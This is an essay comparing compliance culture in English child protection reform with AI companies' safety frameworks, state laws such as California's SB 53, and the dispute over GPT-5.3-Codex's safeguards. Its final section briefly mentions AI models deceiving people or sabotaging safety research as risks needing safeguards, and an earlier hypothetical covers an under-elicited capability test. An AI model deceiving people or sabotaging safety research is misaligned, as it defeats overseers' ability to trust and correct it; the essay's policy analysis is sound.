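# Compliance culture in AI safety governance: lessons from child protection reform

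## Child protection in England and safety rules at AI companies

An organisation has a compliance culture when showing that people followed the rules matters more than whether the rules achieved their purpose. One of the best-documented cases is English child protection, the work that councils, police, health services and courts do to keep children from serious harm. After a series of child deaths, governments added procedures, targets and records. In 2011 a government review concluded that following them had drawn attention away from the children, and attempts to correct this since then have had mixed results. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are now writing safety rules too. They publish policies on how they will test their models for severe dangers, and lawmakers have begun to make such policies compulsory.

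### One case, from referral to court

In a hypothetical case, a teacher notices bruises on a seven-year-old girl's arms and hears two different explanations for them. The school contacts the local council's children's social care department, which has the main legal duty to look into such concerns. This contact is called a referral, and English councils received about 633,000 of them in the year to March 2025, according to the Department for Education's *Children in need* statistics. Police made 28% of them and schools 21%.

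*Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* sets out what happens next. It is the government's statutory guidance, more than 170 pages long, and organisations must follow it unless circumstances are exceptional. A manager with a social work qualification has one working day to decide how to respond to the referral. If the girl's life were at risk, the council could ask a court for an emergency protection order, or the police could remove her at once if there was no time for that. If she seemed to need help but nobody suspected serious harm, the council would assess her as a "child in need" under section 17 of the Children Act 1989.

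An assessment covers the child's development, the capacity of the parents or carers to care for the child, and the wider family and its circumstances. It should finish within 45 working days of the referral, and practitioners must record the reason if it takes longer. The median assessment in 2025 took 33 days. Councils took no further action on 6.5% of referrals and closed another 30.8% after an assessment found the child was not in need.

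The girl's case goes further because her bruises give the council reasonable cause to suspect "significant harm", the legal test on which the later steps depend. The council calls a strategy discussion with at least a social worker, a health practitioner and a police representative. The school would probably come too. They share what they know about the family. The family doctor may have treated an earlier injury, for example, and the police may have been to the house. The council then decides whether to open a section 47 enquiry, an investigation under the Children Act 1989 into whether a child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm.

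A social worker leads the enquiry, seeing the girl alone, interviewing her parents and piecing together the family's history. A paediatrician may examine the bruises. The police run any criminal investigation. If they drop it, the council's question is still open, because a child can be in danger even when the case is too weak to prosecute.

If the enquiry confirms the concern, the council holds an initial child protection conference within 15 working days of the strategy discussion. The parents and the professionals who know the family attend, and someone who does not manage the case chairs the meeting. The conference can put the girl on a child protection plan, which sets out what has to change, by when, and who will do what. A social worker leads the plan. A core group of relatives and practitioners meets within ten working days to fill in the detail. A further conference reviews progress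 within three months, and then at least every six months. On 31 March 2025 there were 49,420 children on such plans, about one in 250.

Most section 47 enquiries do not lead to an initial child protection conference. Councils carried out 230,590 enquiries in the year to March 2025, the most since the series began in 2013, and held 72,100 initial conferences. The ratio fell from nearly one conference for every two enquiries in 2013 to fewer than one for every three in 2025. It is not clear from these figures alone whether councils now investigate families too readily or have become better at helping them without a conference.

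If the plan fails to protect the girl, the council can begin pre-proceedings, the formal stage before court. During this stage it should offer her relatives a meeting to work out whether someone in the family could care for her. The council can then apply to the family court for a care order. A guardian from Cafcass, the family courts' advisory service, represents the girl's interests. The court can make the order only if she is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, and the harm comes from the care she is getting or from her being beyond her parents' control. The order gives the council parental responsibility, shared with her parents.

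Ofsted, the inspectorate for schools and children's services, inspects councils and publishes its judgments. It plays no part in deciding individual cases, but social workers know what its inspectors look for. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) called inspection "a key influence on priorities in frontline practice".

Almost every step in this sequence has a fixed deadline, but the decision itself is left open. No rule can determine which of the two explanations for the bruises is true, or how much weight the social worker should give a frightened child's silence. These questions require professional judgment, which is a trained person's decision about a particular case where no rule settles the answer. The 2026 guidance allows for such judgment and acknowledges that "no system can fully eliminate harm".

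### The deaths and the reforms

The events that shaped this system, in order:

- February 2000: Victoria Climbié, aged eight, died in London after months of abuse by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner. Social workers, police officers and hospital staff had all had contact with her.
- January 2003: Lord Laming, who chaired the public inquiry into her death, published a report with 108 recommendations.
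- August 2007: Peter Connelly, aged 17 months, died of his injuries in Haringey, the London borough where Victoria had also lived. The council had already placed him on its child protection register.
- June 2010 to May 2011: Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, reviewed child protection in England for the government. The Munro Review came out in three reports, in October 2010, February 2011 and May 2011, and called for a move from a "compliance" to a "learning" culture.
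- 2018–19: Practice reviews replaced serious case reviews.

From 1988 to 2019, local agencies in England jointly held a serious case review when a child died or was seriously harmed and abuse or neglect was known or suspected. Its successor, the local child safeguarding practice review (practice review), does a similar job under a national panel.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. A reviewer who knows that a child died will read a cancelled home visit as a warning, though on the day it may have looked like any other cancelled visit. Systems analysis is a method of investigation intended to reduce this bias. Investigators examine why people's actions made sense to them at the time and which working conditions shaped those actions.

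The reforms are continuing. In 2022 a national review examined the murders of two more children, Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson. The government's paper *Multi-agency child protection teams* cites that review, and a wider one from the same year, as finding that agencies still shared information and made joint decisions badly. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 now requires such teams in every council area.

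### AI companies and their safety documents in late 2026

A developer is a company that trains AI models. A frontier developer trains the most capable ones; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system with customers, staff or the public. Examples are a bank whose AI system answers customers and a council whose social workers use an AI tool to write up their visits. A company can be both a developer and a deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs ChatGPT on them.

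Frontier developers set out their safety work in three main kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. In it, the developer typically names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and specifies the safeguards that must be in place once a model comes close to having that ability. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the overall risk from the developer's models. Anthropic is one developer that publishes risk reports.

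Until recently, AI companies' safety rules were all voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will put similar duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers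 can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

In England, central government writes the child protection guidance that 153 councils have to follow, whereas AI companies write the safety frameworks that bind them. The American state laws require developers to have a framework and publish it, but let them decide most of its contents. The United States also has no counterpart to Ofsted for AI companies, and outside scrutiny there still depends largely on evaluators whom the companies choose to let in.

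### Compliance, compliance culture and defensive practice

Following rules is often the right thing to do. Social workers are required to see a child alone because the child may not talk about a violent parent while that parent is in the room. A social worker who sends the parents into the kitchen and spends an hour with the child is following the rule and giving the child a chance to speak freely.

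Suppose a social worker gets five minutes with a girl in the hallway and enters "child seen alone" on the form. The manager checks the form and finds the entry, as an inspector would. If nobody asks what the girl said, and nobody is expected to, the organisation has a compliance culture. Munro contrasted "doing things right", meaning following procedures, with doing the right thing, meaning checking whether children are getting help.

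Defensive practice means choosing an action because it protects the decision-maker from blame, rather than because it best serves the person at risk. A social worker may believe that a family mainly needs help with debt and housing, but still push for a section 47 enquiry that no rule requires, because the file will look better if something later goes wrong. Unlike compliance culture, which describes an organisation, defensive practice is a choice that a single anxious person can make in a well-run office. The two tend to reinforce each other, since a record of following procedure is also a good defence.

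The same distinctions apply at an AI company, as another invented case shows. A safety framework requires a test, before release, of whether a new model can help a novice with dangerous biology. Staff who run the test as thoroughly as they can, and hold the release if the result worries them, are complying. Suppose instead that the model declines most of the questions, one tester suspects that better prompting would get much more out of it, and the release is only days away. The system card truthfully reports that the company ran the test and the model scored below the threshold. If that satisfies everyone involved, the company has a compliance culture. A manager who picks a familiar test over a more revealing one, because the familiar one will be easier to defend to a regulator, is practising defensively. Whether real companies behave in these ways is an empirical question.

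### Why compare the two

Research on child protection comes mostly from social work and public administration, while research on AI safety comes mostly from computer scientists, lawyers and the AI companies themselves. The two literatures seldom cite each other, so a finding about social workers is at best a reason to look for the same thing at AI companies.

Still, child protection is a better place to start than most, because the harm it exists to prevent is severe and rare. *Serious case reviews 1998 to 2019* (Dickens, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) counts 368 serious case reviews for 2014–17, when councils received about 1.9 million referrals, or roughly one review for every 5,200 referrals. Deaths directly caused by maltreatment led to about 28 reviews a year. An office can therefore work badly for years without a death to reveal it, or work well and have one anyway. The disasters that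 safety frameworks are meant to prevent, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands, are rarer still, so a developer has even less chance of learning from outcomes whether its rules work.

The signs are also uncertain in both fields. Munro wrote that the symptoms of abuse and neglect are often ambiguous, and that most children with bruises have simply fallen over. A low score on a dangerous-capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

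Munro listed the strong public feeling that follows a child's death, which she called understandable, among the forces that had made the child protection system defensive. It is harder to say how far a serious AI failure would make developers defensive, because the public has had little experience of one.

The last reason is that England deliberately tried to undo its compliance culture, after a public diagnosis, and people kept records of what happened. Dickens and colleagues could draw on nine government-commissioned overviews of serious case reviews, the last seven of which hold data on more than 1,700 cases. They found many of the same criticisms recurring over two decades, but warned against concluding that people had simply failed to learn, since the work is complex and often ambiguous. AI safety has no comparable record, and California's duty to report incidents is only eleven months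 old.

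## How rules, records and targets grew after child deaths

Before the 1970s, people in Britain generally accepted that professionals could not always tell which children were in danger. According to Munro, there was no public outcry against the professionals when a parent killed a child. That changed after the death of a girl, Maria Colwell, in 1973. The following year, the government issued its first guidance on child abuse, which was seven pages long. The 2010 edition had 390 pages and referred readers to ten other documents totalling 424 pages.

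Much of this growth came from a repeating cycle. A child dies, and an inquiry finds that professionals made mistakes and recommends ways to prevent them. The government or the council turns the recommendations into procedures. Staff then have to record each time they follow a procedure, so that managers can check that they do. Nobody can read the records of thousands of cases, so officials count them and set a target for the count. When another child dies, the next inquiry starts from this larger set of rules.

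### Victoria Climbié and the Laming inquiry

Victoria Climbié's parents let her great-aunt take her to Europe, hoping she would get a better education there. In April 1999 a unit for homeless people in Ealing, west London, referred her to the council's social services. Over the next ten months she became known to three more social services departments, two police child protection teams and a specialist centre run by the NSPCC, a children's charity. Two hospitals admitted her because staff suspected someone was deliberately hurting her. She died on 25 February 2000, the same day Haringey council formally closed her case. The pathologist recorded 128 separate injuries.

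*The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) concluded that the services knew little more about Victoria at the end than when Ealing first heard of her. One hospital left a temporary junior doctor, who knew little about local child protection procedures, to handle her discharge alone. A senior police officer said that in the A to Z of an investigation, the Haringey team's "did not get to B". In the last weeks of Victoria's life, a social worker knocked at the door several times, got no answer and assumed that the family had moved. Victoria may have been a few yards away, tied up in the bath. The inquiry's lawyer listed 12 occasions on which the services could have intervened.

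Laming was amazed that nobody had followed what he called "relatively straightforward procedures" for a child who might be at risk of deliberate harm. None of the missed opportunities required great skill or much time. In some cases, a manager needed only to ask a sensible question or open the case file. Laming thought the law was basically sound and the problem was how it was carried out.

Victoria's case supports this serious argument for procedure. A rule that social workers must see a child before deciding that the family had gone would have required them to keep looking. Knocking again or asking the neighbours took no expertise, though an expert might have done more for her.

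Still, the staff who failed her had plenty of rules. Haringey had 13 separate policy, procedure and guidance documents on children's services. Ealing's manual was so old that it did not mention the Children Act 1989, the main law on the subject. Two senior managers from Haringey suggested that some staff had trouble reading the guidance. Laming thought its length and density were the bigger problem, and he asked for something short enough for busy people to use. He also blamed managers more than front-line staff, and complained that too many senior people had defended their work by pointing to bureaucratic activity instead of results for the public.

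His own report nevertheless asked for much more, and he wanted the authorities to carry out 82 of its 108 recommendations within six months. He proposed a clear line of accountability from the top to the bottom of each organisation, new national and local bodies to oversee children's services, and a study of whether the government could build a database of every child in the country.

In *A Management Solution to Keeping Children Safe*, Sinclair and Corden (2005) disputed both Laming's analysis and his remedy. They argued that he had put much of the blame on the organisation of social services and the mistakes of individuals, and that the evidence did not support this. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, which published their report, summarised their view of his recommendations as "likely to be ineffective or harmful". *Victoria Climbié dies*, a University of Edinburgh history of social work,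 notes that his main findings repeated those of earlier inquiries, which had also found problems with assessment, communication, skills and resources. Laming could still be right about the missed steps, but the repeated findings make it doubtful that telling people again, in more detail, to take those steps would be enough.

### How a recommendation becomes a target

Munro reported that about 70–80% of inquiries in aviation, medicine and other dangerous work had concluded that human error was a significant cause. An inquiry that stops there has few remedies. It can press staff to try harder, add rules that leave them less room for error, or monitor them more closely to catch those who break the rules. Munro found that child protection inquiries had repeatedly called for all three.

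Monitoring changed the work more than anyone seems to have intended. Auditors used to sit down with staff and ask how they had handled a case. This was slow and expensive, so auditors moved to checking an organisation's internal controls, and the written record became the main evidence of what staff had done. From the 1980s, governments also brought targets and performance indicators into public services, hoping to make them as efficient as businesses. In child protection, it is much easier to measure how many days a form takes to complete than whether a child trusts the social worker enough to talk.

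The rule that someone must see the child went through most of this process. Inquiries and reviews had complained for years that professionals did not speak to children enough. In 2000 the government published a national framework for assessing children, which required social workers to see the child as part of an "initial assessment" of the family. They had seven days to finish the assessment and recorded the results on a standard form. A national performance indicator then measured how many assessments each council completed on time, but not whether anyone had listened to the children.

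The history does not fit the cycle neatly. Laming's inquiry strengthened the emphasis on initial assessments but did not create the deadline, because the framework came out in the year Victoria died, three years before he reported. The framework was also meant to correct an earlier imbalance, in which professionals were so absorbed in investigating particular incidents of alleged abuse that they paid too little attention to the child's care as a whole. The government had a good reason for the deadline too, because some cases had been left to drift while children were possibly in danger.

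The guidance grew mainly because officials kept adding advice on good practice. Such advice does little harm when it comes from an experienced colleague, but social workers feel obliged to follow it once it appears in statutory guidance. Munro also described how procedures multiply even without an inquiry. A procedure written for typical families does not fit an unusual one, so somebody writes another to cover the gap. Eventually the manual becomes too long for social workers to find what they need in time to make a decision.

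Munro still saw a need for procedures. They matter most when people who have never worked together have to act jointly, because each needs to know what the others will do. A police officer, a doctor and a social worker may be in this position on the day a child is hurt. Procedures also help beginners get started, and an experienced worker can use them as a checklist after an interruption. But a beginner can follow a procedure without understanding it, and may never feel the need to understand it.

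### The Munro Review's diagnosis

When ministers commissioned the Munro Review, they had decades of reform behind them and the same problems kept turning up in reviews of children's deaths. Munro set out to explain why, and identified four forces that had shaped the system:

- The public cares strongly about children's safety and reacts strongly when a child is killed or badly hurt.
- Many people, including policymakers, believe that professionals could remove the uncertainty from child protection work if they did it properly.
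- Inquiries tend to settle for human error as an explanation without looking at what caused the error.
- Auditors and inspectors give too much weight to the parts of the work that are easy to measure.

Some of these forces are reasonable. People should be upset when a child suffers, and councils should have to show how they spend public money. Munro argued that the damage came from how the forces combined. She made the same point about the resulting reforms, which were often well designed individually but together made it harder to help children.

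A deadline stops a family from waiting for months. A standard form helps a new social worker remember to ask about school and health. Ministers can use a performance indicator to see which councils are slow, and an inspection gives those councils a reason to speed up. But a social worker with an assessment due the next day may still be waiting to hear from the mother and the school, with three other assessments to finish. The quickest way to meet the deadline, complete the form, and do well on the indicator and the inspection is then to write something down and close the case.

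Munro used a thermostat to explain why the system did not correct itself. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the setting on the dial and turns the heating up or down. A council does much the same when it checks whether staff complete their assessments within ten days, the limit in Munro's example. Management theorists call this single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, people also ask whether the dial is at the right setting, which here means asking whether finishing a form in ten days is a good measure of helping a particular child. Managers who rely on the single loop can find out whether staff are "doing things right", in Munro's phrase, but not whether they are doing the right thing.

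A child's death ought to prompt people to ask whether the procedures themselves are at fault. But if staff followed the procedures, the agency can defend itself by saying so, and nobody has to ask. Munro thought this defence could leave the whole field "addicted to prescription". If staff broke the procedures, the obvious response is to enforce them more strictly, so in either case people have little reason to remove a rule.

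Over time, social workers with less freedom to respond to different families also got less satisfaction from the job, and more of them left. Those who remained were less experienced on average, and many councils were giving some of their hardest cases to some of their newest staff, who presumably also relied most on the rules.

Munro offered this chain of causes to illustrate systems thinking, not as a proven model, and no experiment tested it. The review's evidence came largely from more than 450 submissions, visits to ten councils and meetings with people in the field. People unhappy with paperwork were probably more likely to write in. But the complaints came from directors of children's services as well as front-line staff, and matched what researchers had already seen inside council offices.

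### The Integrated Children's System

The Integrated Children's System (ICS) was a national design for the software social workers used to record their cases, from the first referral to a child's time in care. Councils bought their own versions from suppliers, but every version had to meet central requirements. The software led staff through a fixed sequence of steps and kept a permanent record that managers and inspectors could check. Staff had one day to decide what to do about a referral and, if they decided on an initial assessment, seven days to complete it.

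Karen Broadhurst, Sue White, David Wastell and other researchers watched how this worked in practice. *Performing 'Initial Assessment'* (Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) argued that trying to make children safer through formal procedures and IT may have made them less safe. *The Chiasmus of Design* (Wastell, White and Broadhurst) described the fieldwork, which began in 2007 and covered 15 initial assessment teams in five councils: a London borough, an English county, a metropolitan borough in the north of England, a unitary authority (a council that runs all local services in its area) and a rural area of Wales. The researchers spent about 240 days observing everyday work, carried out 60 interviews, ran 10 focus groups and read case files.

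Referrals ranged from 80 a month in some teams to well over 300 in others, and four of the five sites received far more than they could manage. Some staff had an on-screen traffic-light display that showed how much time was left. One team leader, with 50 new contacts to clear by the end of the day, told the researchers that "we are looking to close cases not open them".

The teams had developed ways of closing referrals. They sent them back with a request for more information or passed them to another agency. Researchers heard that teams routinely took no action on children over 13, reasoning that these children must have lived with their problems for a long time and become resilient. In one council, parents got a letter after the first and second reports of domestic violence, and a visit only after the third.

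Busy teams also tended to treat anonymous referrals as malicious, one of the mistakes made in Victoria Climbié's case several years and many reforms earlier. A family friend who wished to remain anonymous had referred her twice, and Laming had identified suspicion of anonymous callers as a source of misjudgment in Ealing and Brent.

The seven-day limit on initial assessments led to further shortcuts. A social worker might skip a call to the school because it was the holidays. When a grandmother reported concerns about a baby, a team leader rang the health visitor, who had seen the baby recently and did not think things were as bad as the grandmother had said. The team took no further action. One manager told a social worker that the form only required the child to have been seen, so the answer could be "yes" if a teacher had seen the child. The social worker, recounting this to the researchers,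 remembered thinking that a teacher had probably seen Victoria Climbié too.

The form for the initial assessment usually had about ten pages and more than twenty boxes for free text. In all five councils, staff had independently started completing the front and back and skipping much of the middle, which contained most of the questions about the child. The software required a separate record for each child in a family, so social workers wrote one general description of "the children" and pasted it into every record. In the busiest teams, managers sometimes asked students to fill in records for cases the students knew nothing about. The software locked each entry after 24 hours, and staff then needed special permission to correct it.

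Some workarounds made children safer. In the trade magazine *Community Care*, White and colleagues described teams that marked an assessment as complete on day seven but quietly kept the case open until they knew more about the family. As a result, the national figures included assessments that nobody had finished. When a team reported honestly, an assessment counted as late even if the parents had kept refusing to let a social worker in, and one manager complained that the software had no box for explaining the delay.

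These observations came from five councils, so they do not show how common each shortcut was across the country. Wastell and colleagues described the tone of their paper as deliberately polemical. They identified conditions in which mistakes were likely but did not measure how many children came to harm. Their closest evidence of harm came from the files of open cases, which showed that some families had gone through several initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before a team took them on.

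The effects of the deadlines are also hard to separate from those of the workload. Teams with fewer referrals and better resources relied less on risky shortcuts, which suggests that more staff would have solved part of the problem. But even in those teams, the deadlines seemed to dominate the work. Good managers also helped. One checked each assessment against the original referral to make sure the social worker had looked at the family's history and noticed any repeated concerns.

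The deadline was too short for many cases, and the form accepted a "yes" from someone who had not been there. Together, these undermined the rule that someone must see the child. The study does not discredit the rule itself, and the social worker whose manager would have accepted a teacher's sighting saw no point in an assessment without seeing the children.

Munro reached similar conclusions about the software, though not entirely independently, because White belonged to the expert group that advised the Munro Review, and both White and Wastell sat on its panel on information technology. The review also collected its own evidence from practitioners, who said that the forms were repetitive, gave little help in analysing a case, and broke up the story of a child's life. Some professionals believed that they had to complete a form before a child could get any support, even when the need was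 obvious. Different social workers often carried out the initial assessment and the longer "core" assessment that could follow it, and the second frequently started again from the beginning.

### How much time went on recording

Munro, citing *When policy o'erleaps itself* (White, Wastell and colleagues, 2010), wrote that the public was amazed to learn in 2009 that some social workers were spending up to 80% of their time on paperwork. This is the best-known figure on social workers' time, but it is the upper limit for some social workers, not an average for all of them. Some of this paperwork is useful, because a parent who may lose a child is entitled to a careful written account of the reasons, and writing one can expose a weak argument. But in a 37-hour week, spending 80% of the time on paperwork leaves about seven and a half hours for everything else, including visits, travel and meetings.

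Recording was also increasing because there were more cases. Councils in England carried out about 390,600 initial assessments in 2009–10, up from 349,000 the year before, according to provisional figures in Munro's first report. At ten pages each, that is nearly four million pages of forms. Core assessments rose faster, from 120,600 to 141,500. Referrals had climbed steeply after the publicity about Peter Connelly's death.

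That death also brought Laming back to the subject, and in his March 2009 progress report for the government he warned about the records themselves. Many of those who gave evidence had told him that an "over-complicated, lengthy and tick-box assessment and recording system" was compromising professional judgment. They feared that it also threatened the direct contact with children and families that he regarded as the core of social work. Six years earlier he had been appalled that staff did not follow simple procedures. The two findings are compatible, since a social worker with a ten-page form to finish has less time to return to a family's home.

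By October 2010 the government had dropped the mandatory requirements for the ICS, and five councils later asked to try more flexible assessment deadlines. Most councils were still using software built to the old requirements. Some suppliers could relax the sequence of steps and shorten the forms fairly easily, but others had built systems that were hard to change, and some councils faced large bills for the work.

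## Whether AI safety documents are replacing safety work

Researchers learned how English councils used their assessment forms by watching staff at work. Few outsiders have had that kind of access to an AI company, so most public evidence is documents the companies publish and arguments over whether the companies followed them.

When a company's documents are complete but an outsider still has doubts about safety, the cause may be any of three problems. The company may have too much paperwork, so that staff who should be testing a model are writing about it instead. Its records may look right although the work behind them was poor or never happened. Or it may have too few requirements, and its records accurately show that it did the little it had to do. The remedies conflict, because cutting requirements would help an overloaded company and harm one that already has too few.

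### How one company's policy became a legal duty

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company defined levels of dangerous capability, listed the safeguards each level would require, and committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025.

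Lawmakers then built on what the companies had written. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has none of these provisions, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called it "a very light-touch approach". SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

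The law's supporters see this as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that companies hold much of the expertise, so the state should let them design their own practices, make them disclose the evidence, and check it. California still has to settle, among other questions, how detailed the frameworks should be. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* is harsher and concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions".

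The English reforms followed children's deaths, whereas the AI rules began with a company's voluntary policy, and legislators adopted the idea before any disaster of the kind the frameworks describe. All twelve AI frameworks together run to somewhat over 100 pages, far fewer than the English guidance of 2010. System cards and risk reports add many more pages, but they are accounts of what a company did, and they get longer as it does more testing.

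### Separate documents for the law

In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) said the company would use the new document to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

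OpenAI made the same split in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" in California and the European Union. The company kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it said remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

One possible motive is to limit liability. A company could be held liable for breaking promises in the document that the state can enforce, so it has a reason to make fewer of them there. Promises in its voluntary policy probably carry less legal risk and are easier to withdraw. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

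There is also a good reason to keep a company's own safety policy separate from what the law requires. Good-practice advice became a burden on English social workers once it was part of statutory guidance. A company with a separate, voluntary policy can write down an ambitious or uncertain idea without making it a legal duty. If every sentence could lead to a fine, lawyers would presumably advise against including most of them.

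OpenAI's legal document has some substance. In it, the company treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better techniques may later reveal more capabilities. It also reports that it has treated models as dangerous when it could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold. But it bases the final decision on "a holistic judgment".

The split between legal and voluntary documents is therefore weak evidence of a compliance culture on its own. The evidence would be stronger if staff began using the legal document to decide releases and let the voluntary one go out of date. Neither company's publications show which document staff consult shortly before a release.

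### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the twelve companies had promised. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion is whether a company defines the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths.

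For each criterion, a framework scored 0% if the company did not mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. "We will" scored higher than "we may consider". The researchers calculated weighted averages in which the four groups counted equally.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because the standard is high. The researchers called it aspirational because they took it from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%.

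Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. None scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Most companies also used phrases such as "as appropriate" that let them avoid pausing.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The criterion covers only what a company wrote about culture in its framework, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the culture is poor. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, scored 75%, partly for a commitment to regular safety drills. Elon Musk's company xAI received 50% for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic received 50% for mandatory training in information security. A company could receive these marks for a well-written paragraph, while one whose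 engineers argue about risk every day would score zero if nobody had written it down.

The same limitation affects the whole study, as its authors acknowledge. A company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document much like a system card. A company can also score well for clearly describing a badly designed process. It might set a clear threshold for dangerous capability that is so high that the tests would catch the danger too late. The scores are good evidence of what outsiders could hold a company to, but poor evidence of how its staff behave.

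Rating documents could even encourage empty paperwork. An AI company can raise its rating by adding sentences, much as English councils met their assessment deadlines by cutting corners. Stelling and colleagues published the reasoning behind all 780 of their scores, so readers can at least see which sentences the scores were based on. But they acknowledged that public ratings may prompt companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

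English child protection guidance became longer and more specific over the years, whereas AI companies' safety frameworks have so far often become vaguer as their models became more capable. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have its safeguards tested externally. Google DeepMind replaced the three internal councils named in one version of its framework with an "appropriate governance function" in the next. OpenAI had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it said it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival already had, Fortune (2025) reported.

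Some vagueness may be justified. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models, and a precise rule about the wrong thing can do harm, as the seven-day limit on initial assessments did. Stelling and colleagues point out that flexible frameworks suit a company that is still learning how to manage risk but give a regulator little to enforce. Lawmakers are now using the frameworks for enforcement. The vagueness has also persisted beyond the versions that the study scored. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) still urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable.

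The frameworks do closely resemble the English system in how they check compliance. Anthropic committed to an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 promised internal audits to check that it was following its own policy. Munro would have called this checking whether people are doing things right. A reviewer working within those limits could confirm that a company ran the required test and wrote the required report, but would have no reason to ask whether the test was any good.

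### Whether the frameworks change what companies do

Bengio and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025, after their own testing could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. These included tighter security and real-time monitoring. Safety frameworks exist to produce decisions like this, and the companies acted without proof of danger. But the information comes from the companies, and Bengio and colleagues also found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. Developers release models too quickly for anyone to collect systematic data. Companies have probably acted on their frameworks at least some of the time, but it is much less certain how far this has reduced the risk.

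A company can also follow a rule in form but not in substance, which is called symbolic compliance. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied it in employers that responded to civil rights laws by creating equal opportunity offices and written grievance procedures. Some of these helped employees and others changed little, but judges increasingly accepted their existence as evidence that an employer was fair. In the English fieldwork, the manager who would have counted a teacher's sighting as "child seen" was complying symbolically.

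*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI development has the conditions for symbolic compliance. It draws on studies of disasters in other industries, where organisations had carried out risk management as an end in itself. Boeing, for example, argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military aircraft. That evidence came from a version that differed in important ways, which pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

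Kroll and colleagues think that much of the current auditing and documentation of AI models is similarly ritualistic, because nobody has shown that it leads to safer outcomes. The challenge is fair, but an analogy with Boeing cannot show that any particular AI company is auditing and documenting its models without making them safer. These practices may also work even though nobody has proved that they do.

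#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first model OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but activated the associated safeguards.

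The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by departing from its own Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model with high cyber risk needed further safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's reply that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability.

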